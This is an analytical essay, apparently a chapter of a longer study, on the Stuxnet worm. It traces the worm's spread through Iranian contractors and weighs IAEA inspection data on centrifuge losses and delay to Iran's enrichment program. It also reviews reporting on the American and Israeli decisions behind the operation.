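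Symantec's researchers noticed the timestamps in November 2010 but had too few copies of the worm to learn much from them, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. Other antivirus companies then sent in their copies, and by February 2011 Symantec had 3,280 different ones. Their logs recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which traced back to ten initial infections at five organizations with offices in Iran. Those ten infections probably involved nine computers at most, though people often describe them as ten machines, because the attackers seem to have infected one computer twice.

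Symantec did not name the organizations, but Kaspersky's researchers worked out who they were, mostly from the network domains in the logs. They were fairly sure of the first four, but the fifth's domain, "Kala", could have belonged to either of two companies. Kalaye Electric seemed more likely because it had developed and made Iran's centrifuges.

| Organization | Business | Starting infections |
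|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | June 23, 2009; April 26, 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 28, 2009; March 23, 2010; May 13, 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | July 7, 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 19, 2009 |
| Kalaye Electric (probably) | Centrifuge development and production | May 11, 2010, on three computers |

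The dates come from Symantec, which warns that a wrong clock or time zone could have distorted any of them. Kaspersky puts the Control-Gostar Jahed infection on July 7 instead. Clock errors matter most for the first infection, which came only 12 hours after the attackers compiled that version. Kaspersky's researchers think this was too fast for somebody to have carried the worm to the company on a memory stick. They may be right, but their argument depends on the accuracy of two clocks, one of them on a computer in Iran. In the Kalaye case, Symantec thinks somebody put the same infected memory stick into all three computers.

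Most of the known spread began with one infected computer at Behpajooh. It was the only starting point of the March 2010 version, which accounts for 69 percent of recorded infections. The computer's address changed six days after the infection, so it may have been a laptop that its owner carried around. On April 24 the worm passed from Behpajooh's network to another that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker. Mobarakeh had a huge number of computers and links to dozens of other companies. Within two or three months the worm had reached thousands of machines, and by July this branch had infected companies in Russia and Belarus.

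The April 2010 version was almost identical to the March one but spread far less, even though the attackers started it on five computers. The difference may therefore have come from where the worm landed. Symantec adds that the difference might also reflect which copies the antivirus companies happened to collect.

Infected computers tried to contact two of the attackers' servers over the internet, and Symantec began monitoring this traffic on July 20, 2010. By September 29 it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and internet addresses from more than 155 countries. The true number of infections was higher, because Symantec could not see computers that had no connection to the servers. Reports of new infections in Iran stopped on August 22, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers.

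Kaspersky's researchers and Zetter gave larger figures without explaining how they arrived at them. Kaspersky's researchers wrote of hundreds of thousands of infected computers, and Zetter of millions, although she added that nobody knows the exact number. Dark Reading wrongly traced all 100,000 infections to the ten starting points, since Symantec had shown this only for the 12,000 in the logs.

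### The officials' account of the escape

Officials gave David Sanger of The New York Times a different account, in the article that D'Ascanio abridges. In the summer of 2010, shortly after a new version had gone into Natanz, they realized that the worm had got out. They blamed an error in the code, which had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer when the computer was connected to the centrifuges. The engineer then left the plant and connected the computer to the internet. The worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed and began copying itself around the world.

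One of the officials who briefed President Obama thought the Israelis had modified the code, and did not know whether Americans had taken part. Vice President Biden was sure the Israelis had gone too far. The article left open who had made the error.

Sanger and his colleagues had first assumed the opposite, that intelligence officials released the worm on the internet hoping it would get into the plant. "In fact, we had it backward," he said in a radio interview that WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) summarizes. His first idea matched the logs more closely, although the attackers started with a few chosen companies rather than the open internet.

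### Testing the laptop story

Langner says the laptop story cannot be true. An infected controller holds only the code that attacks the centrifuges, not the code that infects Windows computers, so an engineer's laptop could not have caught Stuxnet from a controller. This objection works against the story as officials told it, but the laptop could have picked up the worm from another Windows computer at the plant, and an official with no technical background might have confused that computer with a controller.

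Langner also objects that connecting one laptop to the internet would not have sent Stuxnet around the world. Some worms try internet addresses at random until they find a vulnerable computer, but Stuxnet spread only between computers on the same network or through memory sticks and shared files. He thinks contractors carried it. A contractor who worked at Natanz would also have plugged a laptop into the network of, say, a cement plant, where the worm would have infected other contractors' laptops and then spread to their clients. Some of these companies had private connections to offices abroad, which the worm could cross as if they were part of the local network.

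The logs are also evidence against the officials' account, but their first entries don't rule out an escape from Natanz. If a contractor had carried the worm into the plant and an engineer had later carried it out, a contractor's computer would still be the first entry in the log. The later entries are better evidence. In the largest branch, Kaspersky's researchers found that the worm went from Behpajooh's network to the steel maker's, and nothing in the path they describe required a visit to Natanz. This branch alone could explain most of the recorded infections. However, the logs cover only about an eighth of the infections Symantec counted, and some smaller branch may have come out of the plant.

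### Why the attackers let it spread

Stuxnet's programmers built it to spread. Symantec found that it could copy itself through memory sticks, shared folders, flaws in the Windows print and file-sharing services, Siemens database servers and Siemens project files. The programmers had to write and test each method. Dale Peterson, a control-system specialist, concluded in *Stuxnet analysis* that the worm's ability to spread could not have been a programming error. He thought it might have been a management error, if the people in charge did not understand how far the worm could go.

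The attackers had a practical reason to take the risk, because the worm could cross the air gap only if somebody carried it in on a memory stick. They had probably relied on an insider before. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who entered Natanz posing as a mechanic. Paganini's summary of their findings, *The role of a secret Dutch mole in the US-Israeli Stuxnet attack*, describes delivery of the first version as a more manual process. If the attackers later lost that access, as Langner suspects, a worm that spread by itself could have replaced the insider.

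They also used up valuable tools. In written answers in *Fully Operational* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's official record of the hearing, Zetter counts five attacks on previously unknown flaws, though Microsoft fixed one of the flaws before the attackers could use it. Such attacks are expensive to develop and lose most of their value once discovered. She infers that the attackers were determined, or desperate, to reach their target.

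It is harder to say how much spread the attackers expected. Among other limits in the code, Stuxnet deleted itself from a memory stick after infecting three computers, which suggests that its makers wanted it to spread slowly. Langner believes they foresaw and accepted infections elsewhere, because the worm sent each infected computer's name and address to their servers. He thinks they could have used this information to learn about the contractors' other clients, and perhaps about secret nuclear sites. Zetter thinks the attackers became reckless, and Kaspersky's researchers blame "certain errors or design flaws". Langner's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the information would have been useful whether or not the attackers expected 100,000 infections.

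Part of the officials' account may still be right. The March 2010 version was the first to exploit the memory-stick flaw that Microsoft fixed that August, and it spread most widely. Perhaps Israel made this change without full American agreement, and officials later described a decision they disliked as an error. But nothing in the code shows who made the change, and the June 2009 version could already copy itself between computers. Peterson suspects that Sanger's sources were too senior to understand the technical details. Sanger also left some of these details out of his book at the government's request, so the public account may be missing something that would make it more coherent.

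The worm malfunctioned at least once, in the crashes that led the Iranian customer to ask for help. Malware meant to stay hidden should not make computers restart. Ulasen never publicly explained what caused the crashes, and officials described a different error. It is also unclear exactly how the later versions got into Natanz, since no log from a computer inside the plant is public.

### Private companies and the loss of secrecy

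The companies that exposed Stuxnet worked for their customers, and several were outside the reach of both attackers. VirusBlokAda was Belarusian, Kaspersky's company Russian and Langner's German. The American companies did just as much to expose it. Microsoft fixed the flaws, Verisign revoked the stolen certificates, and Symantec publicly explained how the malware hid in controllers and helped to warn infected organizations. They responded as they would have to any other worm, even though Obama had decided to continue the attacks.

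Once the worm was on thousands of computers, the secrecy of Olympic Games depended on people the planners did not control. Any antivirus company with a copy could study it and send it to others. Iran benefited from their work without having to publish anything itself. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the attackers' servers, which by Langner's account ended their remaining online control.

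The companies could explain how Stuxnet worked and eventually where it was aimed, but they had no power to demand documents, question officials or hold anyone accountable for the attack. Ulasen said he and his colleagues never publicly speculated about who had made it or why.

The discovery also owed a lot to luck. Stuxnet 0.5 had been in a public malware-scanning service since November 2007, but no company had recognized it. Criminals were already using the memory-stick flaw in malware in November 2008, and a security magazine described the flaw in the Windows print service in April 2009, but Microsoft fixed neither until the summer of 2010. VirusBlokAda lacked the staff for a thorough analysis. Ulasen took up the case partly because the Iranian specialist who reported the crashes, and who asked him never to reveal his name, was a friend. Ulasen later wondered what would have happened if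 they had not been friends.

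## What inspection records show about damage and delay

In February 2010, four months before VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet, IAEA inspectors reported that Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades at Natanz, emptied another cascade and begun emptying one more. The inspectors did not know about the worm, so no theory of sabotage can have influenced what they wrote. They also worked for neither the attackers nor Iran, both of which had reasons to misstate the damage. Their reports are therefore the best outside check on what the campaign achieved.

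### How inspectors count centrifuges and weigh uranium

The IAEA reports on Iran about every three months, always under the title *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The reports of November 2009, February 2010, September 2010 and November 2010 cover the period that matters here.

Iran has to submit design information, which tells inspectors the planned layout of the plant. Inspectors also visit the halls, and they did so without warning 35 times between March 2007 and February 2010. They keep seals and cameras on the cascades and on the stations where gas enters and leaves. For each cascade, they note whether Iran is feeding it with uranium hexafluoride, holding it under vacuum or leaving it idle. Centrifuges under vacuum contain no gas but usually spin.

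Inspectors measure the uranium by reading load cells, electronic scales that weigh the gas going in and the enriched and depleted gas coming out. The agency calibrates these readings independently. Input and output never match exactly because some gas stays in the plant, mostly in cold traps. Between November 2008 and October 2009, 10,412 kg went in and 9,894 kg came out. Iran's quarterly production figures include an estimate of what is still inside. Inspectors verify the whole inventory about once a year, and those totals are more reliable.

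The centrifuge totals are less exact than they look. The agency reported 8,692 installed machines for November 2009 and 8,610 for late January 2010. These figures equal 53 and 52.5 cascades of 164 machines, so the inspectors seem to have counted cascades and multiplied. The total fell by only 82, so they evidently still counted the 11 damaged cascades as full, and the two totals alone don't show the breakage.

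Inspectors also never saw the plant's control equipment well enough to identify it. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for. In 2010 the agency complained that the plant's operators had broken several seals, which Iran said was an accident. Iran also admitted that it had underestimated the gas left in the plant. With the corrected figures, the agency found that the accounts for the year to November 2009 balanced within normal measurement error.

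### The breakage of late 2009 and early 2010

The plant's first production unit, A24, ran almost normally throughout, but the second, A26, did not. The table combines the agency's figures with a tabulation by Albright and colleagues. Its last two columns show the number of cascades in the whole plant multiplied by 164.

| Date | A26 cascades enriching | A26 under vacuum | A26 out of service | Centrifuges enriching, whole plant | Enriching or under vacuum, whole plant |
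|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4,592 | 5,904 |
| November 2, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 3,936 | 5,904 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 3,772 | 4,100 |
| May 24, 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3,936 | 5,084 |
| August 28, 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3,772 | 4,756 |

Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The IAEA wrote only that Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges", but its cameras support the estimate. They showed workers hauling away crates of broken equipment, according to Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*. Over six months from late 2009 to spring 2010, Iran removed more than 10 percent of the plant's roughly 9,000 machines and installed hundreds of new ones.

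These dates fit the infection logs, which show the worm reaching the first Iranian contractors in June and July 2009. In November 2010 the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which also points to mid-2009.

The trouble in A26 began a little early, though. Iran was enriching in 12 of A26's cascades in June 2009 but in only 10 by August 12, about seven weeks after the first known infection of a contractor. Perhaps the worm reached the plant quickly, or the older valve attack was responsible, or Iran was having ordinary problems that Stuxnet then made worse.

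Albright and colleagues considered whether the centrifuges in A26 failed because Iran had built them from bad parts. They thought it odd that A26, the second unit, would be worse made than A24, the first, and bad parts would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. A26 could have been the first unit with Iranian-made parts only if Iran had secretly received up to 2,500 more Pakistani centrifuges for A24, and there is no evidence of that.

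Sabotage alone also doesn't explain why A24 showed no obvious damage. Its operators may have replaced broken machines quickly, or it may have had equipment that Stuxnet did not target. Stuxnet is still the better explanation for the losses in A26, given the timing and how closely the code matched the plant.

### The officials' later date

The New York Times account that D'Ascanio abridges places the big loss at least half a year later. Officials said a new version of the worm brought down just under 1,000 centrifuges within a week of President Obama's decision in the summer of 2010 to continue the attacks. According to the article, Iran had 5,000 centrifuges spinning at the time, and the loss was temporary.

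The figure of 5,000 fits the inspection data if it includes machines under vacuum. Iran had 5,084 centrifuges enriching or under vacuum on May 24, 2010, and 4,756 on August 28, a drop of 328 machines, or two cascades. Monthly production also fell only slightly, from 120 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride to 116 kg in the period that ended in early August, according to *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010). It then averaged about 140 kg a month until mid-October, going by the agency's totals.

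Inspectors could have missed a short stoppage that began and ended between two of their counts. But the cameras should have recorded a loss that required Iran to replace 1,000 machines, and the removals that Warrick describes ended in the spring.

A real disturbance came later that year. By Iran's estimate, production fell to about 104 kg a month in the second half of October. A story on the Fox News website also quoted a diplomat describing a drop in output between September and early November. On November 5 the agency counted 8,426 centrifuges in 54 cascades. Iran had enlarged six of the cascades to 174 machines, so all 54 would have held 8,916 if full, 490 more than the agency counted. On November 16 Iran was feeding no cascades, and by November 22 it had 28 running again.

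Albright and his co-authors could not tell whether Stuxnet had caused the shutdown or Iran had stopped the plant to clean out the worm. The 29 cascades in use on November 5 contained 4,816 machines, close to the officials' 5,000, but the shutdown came months after the date the officials gave and stopped the whole plant.

Most likely, somebody misdated the previous winter's losses to the summer of 2010. "Just under 1,000" would fit six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues also equated their estimate of 1,000 with about six cascades. The date matters for judging Obama's decision to continue after the worm escaped, because the officials presented the loss of the 1,000 centrifuges as a result of that decision. If Iran had already lost them by the spring, the inspection records show little gain from it.

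### Working out the size of the loss

One thousand machines were 11.5 percent of the 8,692 installed in November 2009. At an ordinary breakage rate of 10 percent a year, or about 870 machines, Iran would have lost about 215 in the three months between the early November and late January counts, and about 435 over the six months that Warrick describes. The excess was therefore roughly 565 to 785 machines, or more if the 10 percent applied only to spinning centrifuges, since about a third of those installed were not spinning.

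Engineers measure the capacity of a centrifuge in separative work units, or SWU. The unit expresses how much effort it takes to separate a given amount of uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part. The formula is

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), with V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, the waste and the feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each.

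Between the inventories of November 22, 2009, and October 17, 2010, Iran fed 13,597 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the plant and produced 1,327 kg of enriched material. Uranium makes up about 68 percent of each weight. The agency calculated that the product averaged 3.37 percent enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, so the waste must have contained about 0.42 percent, ignoring gas left in the plant. The formula for separative work then gives roughly 3,000 SWU in 329 days, or 3,300 a year. If an average of about 3,850 machines were enriching, each contributed about 0.85 SWU a year.

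A thousand such machines would provide about 850 SWU a year, roughly a quarter of the plant's output at the time, but few of the machines Iran lost seem to have been enriching. In A26 the number of cascades in production stayed at six, and the 11 damaged cascades appear to have come from the 12 that were under vacuum. Across the whole plant, the number of cascades enriching fell by only one between November and January, a loss of about 140 SWU a year, and was back to 24 by May.

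The production figures point the same way.

| Period between verified inventories | Enriched uranium hexafluoride produced | Monthly average | Feed used per kg of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2008 – November 22, 2009 | 969 kg | 80 kg | 11.5 kg |
| November 22, 2009 – October 17, 2010 | 1,327 kg | 123 kg | 10.2 kg |

Output rose by about half in the period that included the breakage. Iran estimated that it produced 257 kg in the worst months, from November 23 to January 29, or about 115 kg a month. That estimate is less certain because only 159 kg had come out of the plant by then, but the next inventory confirmed the higher rate.

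Albright and colleagues noticed that the amount of feed Iran used for each kilogram of product rose after February 2010, from a ratio of about 9.8 to 11, which is one possible sign of damage. However, the 9.8 figure depends on Iran's uncertain estimate for the winter, and the ratio had been even higher in the year before the breakage.

The sabotage may have had an effect even though output rose. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have protected its production by replacing broken machines first in the cascades that were enriching uranium. They also point out that the plant's output remained far below what its designers intended.

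### How long was the delay?

Officials have put the delay to Iran's program at one to two years. They published no calculation, so outsiders can't check what the estimate includes. It might refer to the stock of enriched uranium, the growth of the plant or the time Iran would need to make a bomb, and Stuxnet may not have affected these equally.

In a February 2011 update, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. The Iran Times printed both parts of this assessment and reported that Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, had quoted only the part about enriched uranium. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported the Institute's estimate that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges.

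The Institute also suggested that the losses might matter more than their number implies, because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all. It had already used enough for about 10,000, including an estimated 1,000 that broke in routine operation. The 1,000 lost to Stuxnet would then have equaled 20 to 50 percent of the number it could still build. This argument depends on a shortage that outsiders could only estimate, and Iran kept increasing the number of centrifuges it operated until 2013.

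Any figure for the delay depends on how many centrifuges Iran would have run without Stuxnet. Albright, Stricker and Walrond calculated that each working machine produced 0.0313 kg of enriched material a month in the summer of 2010. The next table uses that rate to calculate how much less material Iran would have produced over a year under four assumptions. The last column converts the shortfall into months of production at the actual rate of 123 kg a month.

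| Without Stuxnet, Iran would also have run | Extra machines | Missing material | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more machines than it did | 0 | 0 kg | None |
| The 1,000 it replaced | 1,000 | 376 kg | 3 months |
| All 11 disconnected cascades | 1,804 | 678 kg | 5½ months |
| Every machine idle or under vacuum in August 2010 | 5,084 | 1,910 kg | 15½ months |

The first assumption is reasonable because Iran had plenty of spare machines before the breakage. On November 2, 2009, it had 4,756 installed centrifuges that were not enriching, so a shortage of machines probably did not limit production. But Iran may have kept machines idle because others were breaking and it did not know why. The Institute believes Iran shut down many cascades for months, which probably limited the damage. If so, some of the lost production resulted from Iran's caution, and a count of broken machines would not include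 it.

Only the last assumption gives a delay within the officials' range, and it requires Stuxnet to be responsible for every idle machine in the plant, including the thousands already idle in November 2009. The officials could have had other effects in mind, such as Iran's loss of confidence in its engineers and suppliers. The inspection reports can't show which assumption is right, because they don't show what Iran would have done with its centrifuges without Stuxnet. Iran's internal plans for A26 and A28 would help most, but Iran has not published them.

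### Barzashka's case that Stuxnet helped Iran

Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), a study of the inspection data, was the sharpest challenge to the officials. She found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and judged that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), she also showed that the number of centrifuges had risen since the worm's discovery. The agency also recorded an increase, from 3,772 centrifuges in the cascades Iran was feeding in August 2010 to 4,816 in early November, before the short shutdown.

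In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, Barzashka conceded that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet, but said there was evidently "no setback during that period". Her concession gives critics their strongest argument, because a program can grow every month and still be a year behind where it would have been. Her method compares the plant before and after the attack, so it can rule out a lasting collapse but not slower growth. The summary of *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* on the journal's website calls the claim that Stuxnet stalled the program "easily refuted", which is too strong if "stalled" includes slower growth.

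She also argued that Stuxnet helped Iran on balance if its government wanted a bomb or a greater ability to build one. The attack exposed weaknesses that Iran could fix and made it more careful about protecting its nuclear sites. The rest of the world believed the program had suffered a serious setback, which let Iran advance with less attention.

The first half of this argument needs more support than she gives it. Better computer security helps Iran only against later attacks, so it could outweigh the damage from Stuxnet only if it prevented something worse. Her point about attention is more plausible but hard to test. Inspectors kept publishing centrifuge counts every three months, and any government that read their reports could see that enrichment was continuing.

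The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article, takes the opposite view, that Stuxnet delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the nuclear deal, though it does not claim that the worm pushed either side to negotiate. But Iran did not agree to freeze parts of its program until November 2013, almost four years after the breakage. According to a Cato Institute commentary, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. The stockpile might have grown even faster without Stuxnet, but over such a long period the worm's effect is hard to separate from those of sanctions and other sabotage.

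### What the attack cost and what it was worth

Even a small delay might be worthwhile if it was cheap. Two scholars used Stuxnet to test the common belief that computer attacks favor the attacker, and both concluded that the case was evidence that they favor the defender.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay examined what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet gives weak states an advantage over strong ones, that attacking is becoming easier and defending harder, and that attackers' anonymity undermines deterrence. He used the security companies' analyses to assess Stuxnet's technical effects, and inspection reports, the Institute's studies and press accounts to assess its effects on Natanz.

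Lindsay found that Stuxnet produced at best a "temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", as quoted in the Cato commentary. The attack was also so complex that it would mainly suit states that were already powerful. He thinks such attacks are most attractive when deterrence makes open war too dangerous.

The inspection data support this last point less well than the first, because they bear on the damage at one plant, while the claim about strong and weak states depends on who else could build something similar. The first attack of its kind may also cost far more than later ones, because the attackers have to work out methods that others can study afterwards. A weak state could also choose an easier target than Natanz. Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar who had also written about the perils of a "cyber revolution", debated the question with Lindsay in a published exchange, *A Cyber Disagreement*.

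Four years later, Slayton compared costs and benefits directly in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She argued that the balance between attack and defense depends on what an operation costs each side, how much each side values the outcome and how well each organization manages complex systems, not on the technology alone. On this view, attackers often seem to have the advantage because their goals are fairly simple and the defenders are poorly managed. That advantage shrinks when attackers try to break machinery rather than just steal or delete data.

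According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Slayton used this method to conclude that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective. This is plausible given what analysts know about the preparations. The attackers needed centrifuges to test on, detailed knowledge of the plant and several previously unknown flaws in Windows, while Iran could replace broken machines from stock. Her conclusion is still an estimate, because neither side has published its costs. Her view of the wider balance between cyber offense and defense is also contested. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars seem to lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage but have reached no consensus.

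The best reply to Slayton uses her own rule that value counts as well as cost. The United States could have spent much more than Iran lost and still judged the operation worthwhile if it valued even a few months' delay highly enough. If the program also kept Israel from bombing Natanz, as American officials hoped, avoiding a war could have been worth more than all the centrifuges in the plant. But Israel may have had other reasons to hold back, and inspectors' centrifuge counts can't show why it did.

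## What participants told reporters about the secret decisions

Inspectors could not see who had ordered the attacks or what those people expected to gain, and nearly everything the public knows about that comes from three journalists. David Sanger of The New York Times spent 18 months interviewing current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom let him use their names. He used the interviews in an article, adapted from his book *Confront and Conceal*, that D'Ascanio abridges. Kim Zetter spent two years on her book about Stuxnet and interviewed dozens of people, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries. Huib Modderkolk of the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant investigated the Netherlands' part, first with Zetter in 2019 and later in a long article in January 2024.

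### Bush, Cartwright and the Libyan centrifuges

By Sanger's account, President Bush heard the proposal in 2006, when his other options looked bad. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks wanted him to consider bombing Iran's nuclear sites before they could make fuel for a weapon. The administration reviewed its military options several times and concluded that an attack would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results. The CIA had also tried sabotage for years, slipping faulty parts and designs into Iran's program, including power supplies altered to blow up, but this had achieved little.

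General James Cartwright was then head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for many of America's nuclear forces, and had set up a small cyber unit there. He and intelligence officials whom Sanger does not name proposed to Bush and his national security team that the United States break into the computers that ran the centrifuges. Bush was skeptical but approved the effort. Expectations were low, and one participant told Sanger the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and buy some time.

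To map the plant, programmers first wrote a small program called a beacon, which would record how the controllers connected to the centrifuges and send the results to the NSA. In a June 2012 interview on the radio show Fresh Air, Sanger said that an Iranian engineer had carried the beacon in, either willingly or without knowing it. After months of mapping, the NSA and Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit with comparable skills, developed the worm.

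The officials in charge of Olympic Games needed centrifuges to test the worm on. The United States had some in storage at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee, which Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had handed over after giving up his nuclear program in 2003. He had bought them from A. Q. Khan's network, which had also supplied Iran. The officials borrowed some of these machines, built replicas, and began what they called destructive testing. They divided the work among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not figure out its purpose. Sanger believed that the controllers were in one place and the centrifuges in others.

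Dividing the work kept the operation secret, but it also removed a possible check. The laboratory staff knew more than almost anyone about how centrifuges fail, but because they did not know about the operation, they could not object to it or warn anyone of its risks.

After several false starts, the malware destroyed its first machines. Sanger reports that toward the end of Bush's term, the rubble of a centrifuge was spread out on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

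Zetter tells these events in a different order. According to Zero Day, the test took place in early 2006, and Bush authorized the operation after he saw the results and understood that it could succeed. In Sanger's article, Bush approves the effort first and sees the rubble much later, although Sanger said in the radio interview that the rubble convinced Bush to go ahead.

Sanger's version is hard to reconcile with the code. Somebody submitted Stuxnet 0.5 to a public scanning service in November 2007, so the malware existed more than a year before Bush left office. The two might fit if the rubble came from tests of the second attack. Sanger's sources described tests in which the worm suddenly sped up or slowed down the centrifuges, as the versions compiled from June 2009 onward did. Stuxnet 0.5 closed valves instead, and his article never mentions valves. Security companies had not yet published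 anything about the valve attack in 2012, and his sources may not have known about it or may have chosen not to mention it. But Sanger also writes that centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, before the attackers compiled any known version of the speed attack, so his sources may have merged the two attacks into one story.

The order of events matters because it changes what Bush approved. In Zetter's version, he saw that the weapon worked and then authorized its use. In Sanger's article, he approved a search for information that turned into a weapon in stages, and the article gives no date for his approval of the first attack. When a program grows this way, nobody may ever have to weigh all of it in a single decision.

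### Why the Americans brought Israel in

The United States wanted Israel's help partly because Israel had the programmers of Unit 8200 and detailed intelligence about operations at Natanz. American officials also had to convince the Israelis that the sabotage was working, to keep them from bombing the plant. Several officials told Sanger that the only way to do this was to involve the Israelis deeply in every part of the program.

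President Obama inherited this reasoning. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Views from the Newsroom*, the transcript of a 2012 public discussion, Sanger said Obama had considered Olympic Games the best chance of keeping Israel from attacking. Sanger thought it might have gained some time, but he did not rule out a later attack.

This is mostly an American account of what would influence Israel. Sanger interviewed Israeli officials, but his article doesn't name any Israeli who approved the program or describe any decision by Israel's government. Israel could have welcomed the sabotage and still kept its plans for an air strike. If so, the partnership gave American officials less influence than they hoped for.

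The partnership also had a drawback, because Israel could now change the weapon. One of Obama's briefers suspected that Israel had done so before the worm escaped. Sanger was more definite in the radio interview, saying that the escaped version came largely from Israel, with some American help. Even if the briefer was wrong about the cause, he was telling Obama that the U.S. government did not know who had last altered a weapon Obama had authorized.

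### Obama's approvals

A few days before Obama's inauguration in January 2009, Bush met him at the White House and urged him to preserve two secret programs, Olympic Games and the drone campaign in Pakistan. Obama took the advice. Sanger described the meeting as private, so he must have heard about it secondhand unless one of the two presidents talked to him.

Obama then followed the operation closely. Every few weeks its designers came to the Situation Room with a huge fold-out diagram of Iran's nuclear facilities, which they called the "horse blanket". They explained what the latest version of the worm had or hadn't done and what they wanted to try next. Obama authorized each new step, some of them riskier than anything before, but he didn't choose which centrifuges to attack. If this account is right, responsibility on the American side is fairly clear, because the president approved the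 attacks repeatedly and with a good deal of information.

Obama had two main worries, according to Sanger's sources. He feared that if the United States admitted using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers would use the admission to justify their own attacks. An aide recalled that they had discussed the "irony" more than once, since no country depends more on computers than the United States. Obama also kept asking whether the worm could harm civilians, such as by cutting off power to hospitals or towns near the plant, and he narrowed the program somewhat as a result. Sanger told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Obama got past the question of Iran's sovereignty "very easily".

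Nobody seems to have written down general rules. Another aide told Sanger that the administration resisted developing a grand theory for a weapon whose possibilities it was still discovering. At the same event, the Newsweek journalist Daniel Klaidman described how lawyers at the State and Defense Departments argued for weeks or months over the legality of individual drone strikes. Neither Sanger's article nor his radio interview describes a comparable legal debate about Olympic Games. One may have taken place in secret, but the reported discussions were about consequences, and Obama himself raised most of the doubts.

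### The meeting in the summer of 2010

Sanger's book opens with the meeting at which Obama had to decide whether to stop the operation. The article places the meeting within days of the worm's escape. That timing can't be exact, because infection logs show the worm spreading among Iranian companies from June 2009. The meeting probably came soon after officials learned that outsiders had found the worm.

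The article names five people in the room. CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and Cartwright, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, brought the news to Obama and Vice President Biden. In the radio interview, Sanger mentioned an "array of other officials" without naming them. Some of these people must have talked, because he attributes quotations to members of the national security team who were there.

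Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" He also asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant, and got hedged answers. Biden angrily blamed the Israelis. The briefers could not tell Obama how much Iran had learned about the worm, but they showed him signs that it was still doing damage. Obama said he didn't think they had enough information, but he let the attacks continue in the meantime. Sanger said in the radio interview that Obama had concluded the Iranians were probably confused.

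Sanctions had not yet reduced Iran's oil revenues, and Obama told aides that if Olympic Games failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work. Israel might attack Iran, starting a conflict that could spread across the region. A worm that did nothing to most of the computers it infected must have seemed a tolerable risk by comparison.

The evidence of continuing damage is more doubtful. By inspectors' counts, the number of centrifuges enriching or under vacuum fell only modestly that summer, and most of the breakage had happened the previous winter. Either the briefers presented old damage as new, or they had information the inspectors lacked, or Sanger's sources misremembered what they had told the president.

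All three briefers also had a stake in the program. Sanger calls them crucial players in Olympic Games, and Cartwright had helped to propose it four years earlier. They were therefore reporting on the failure of their own operation while supplying the evidence for continuing it. Sanger doesn't describe anyone arguing for a halt. His list includes no Israeli, member of Congress, lawyer, diplomat or official responsible for protecting American computers, to which the worm had now spread. Some of these people may have been among the unnamed officials, so the list doesn't prove that nobody consulted them.

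### The agent who is said to have brought the code in

The first public hint of a Dutch role came nearly two years before anyone identified Stuxnet. In late August 2008 the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, had run a highly secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's arms industry. The story, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008), added that the service had recently recalled an agent because it expected an American attack. The report is valuable because knowledge of Stuxnet can't have influenced it.

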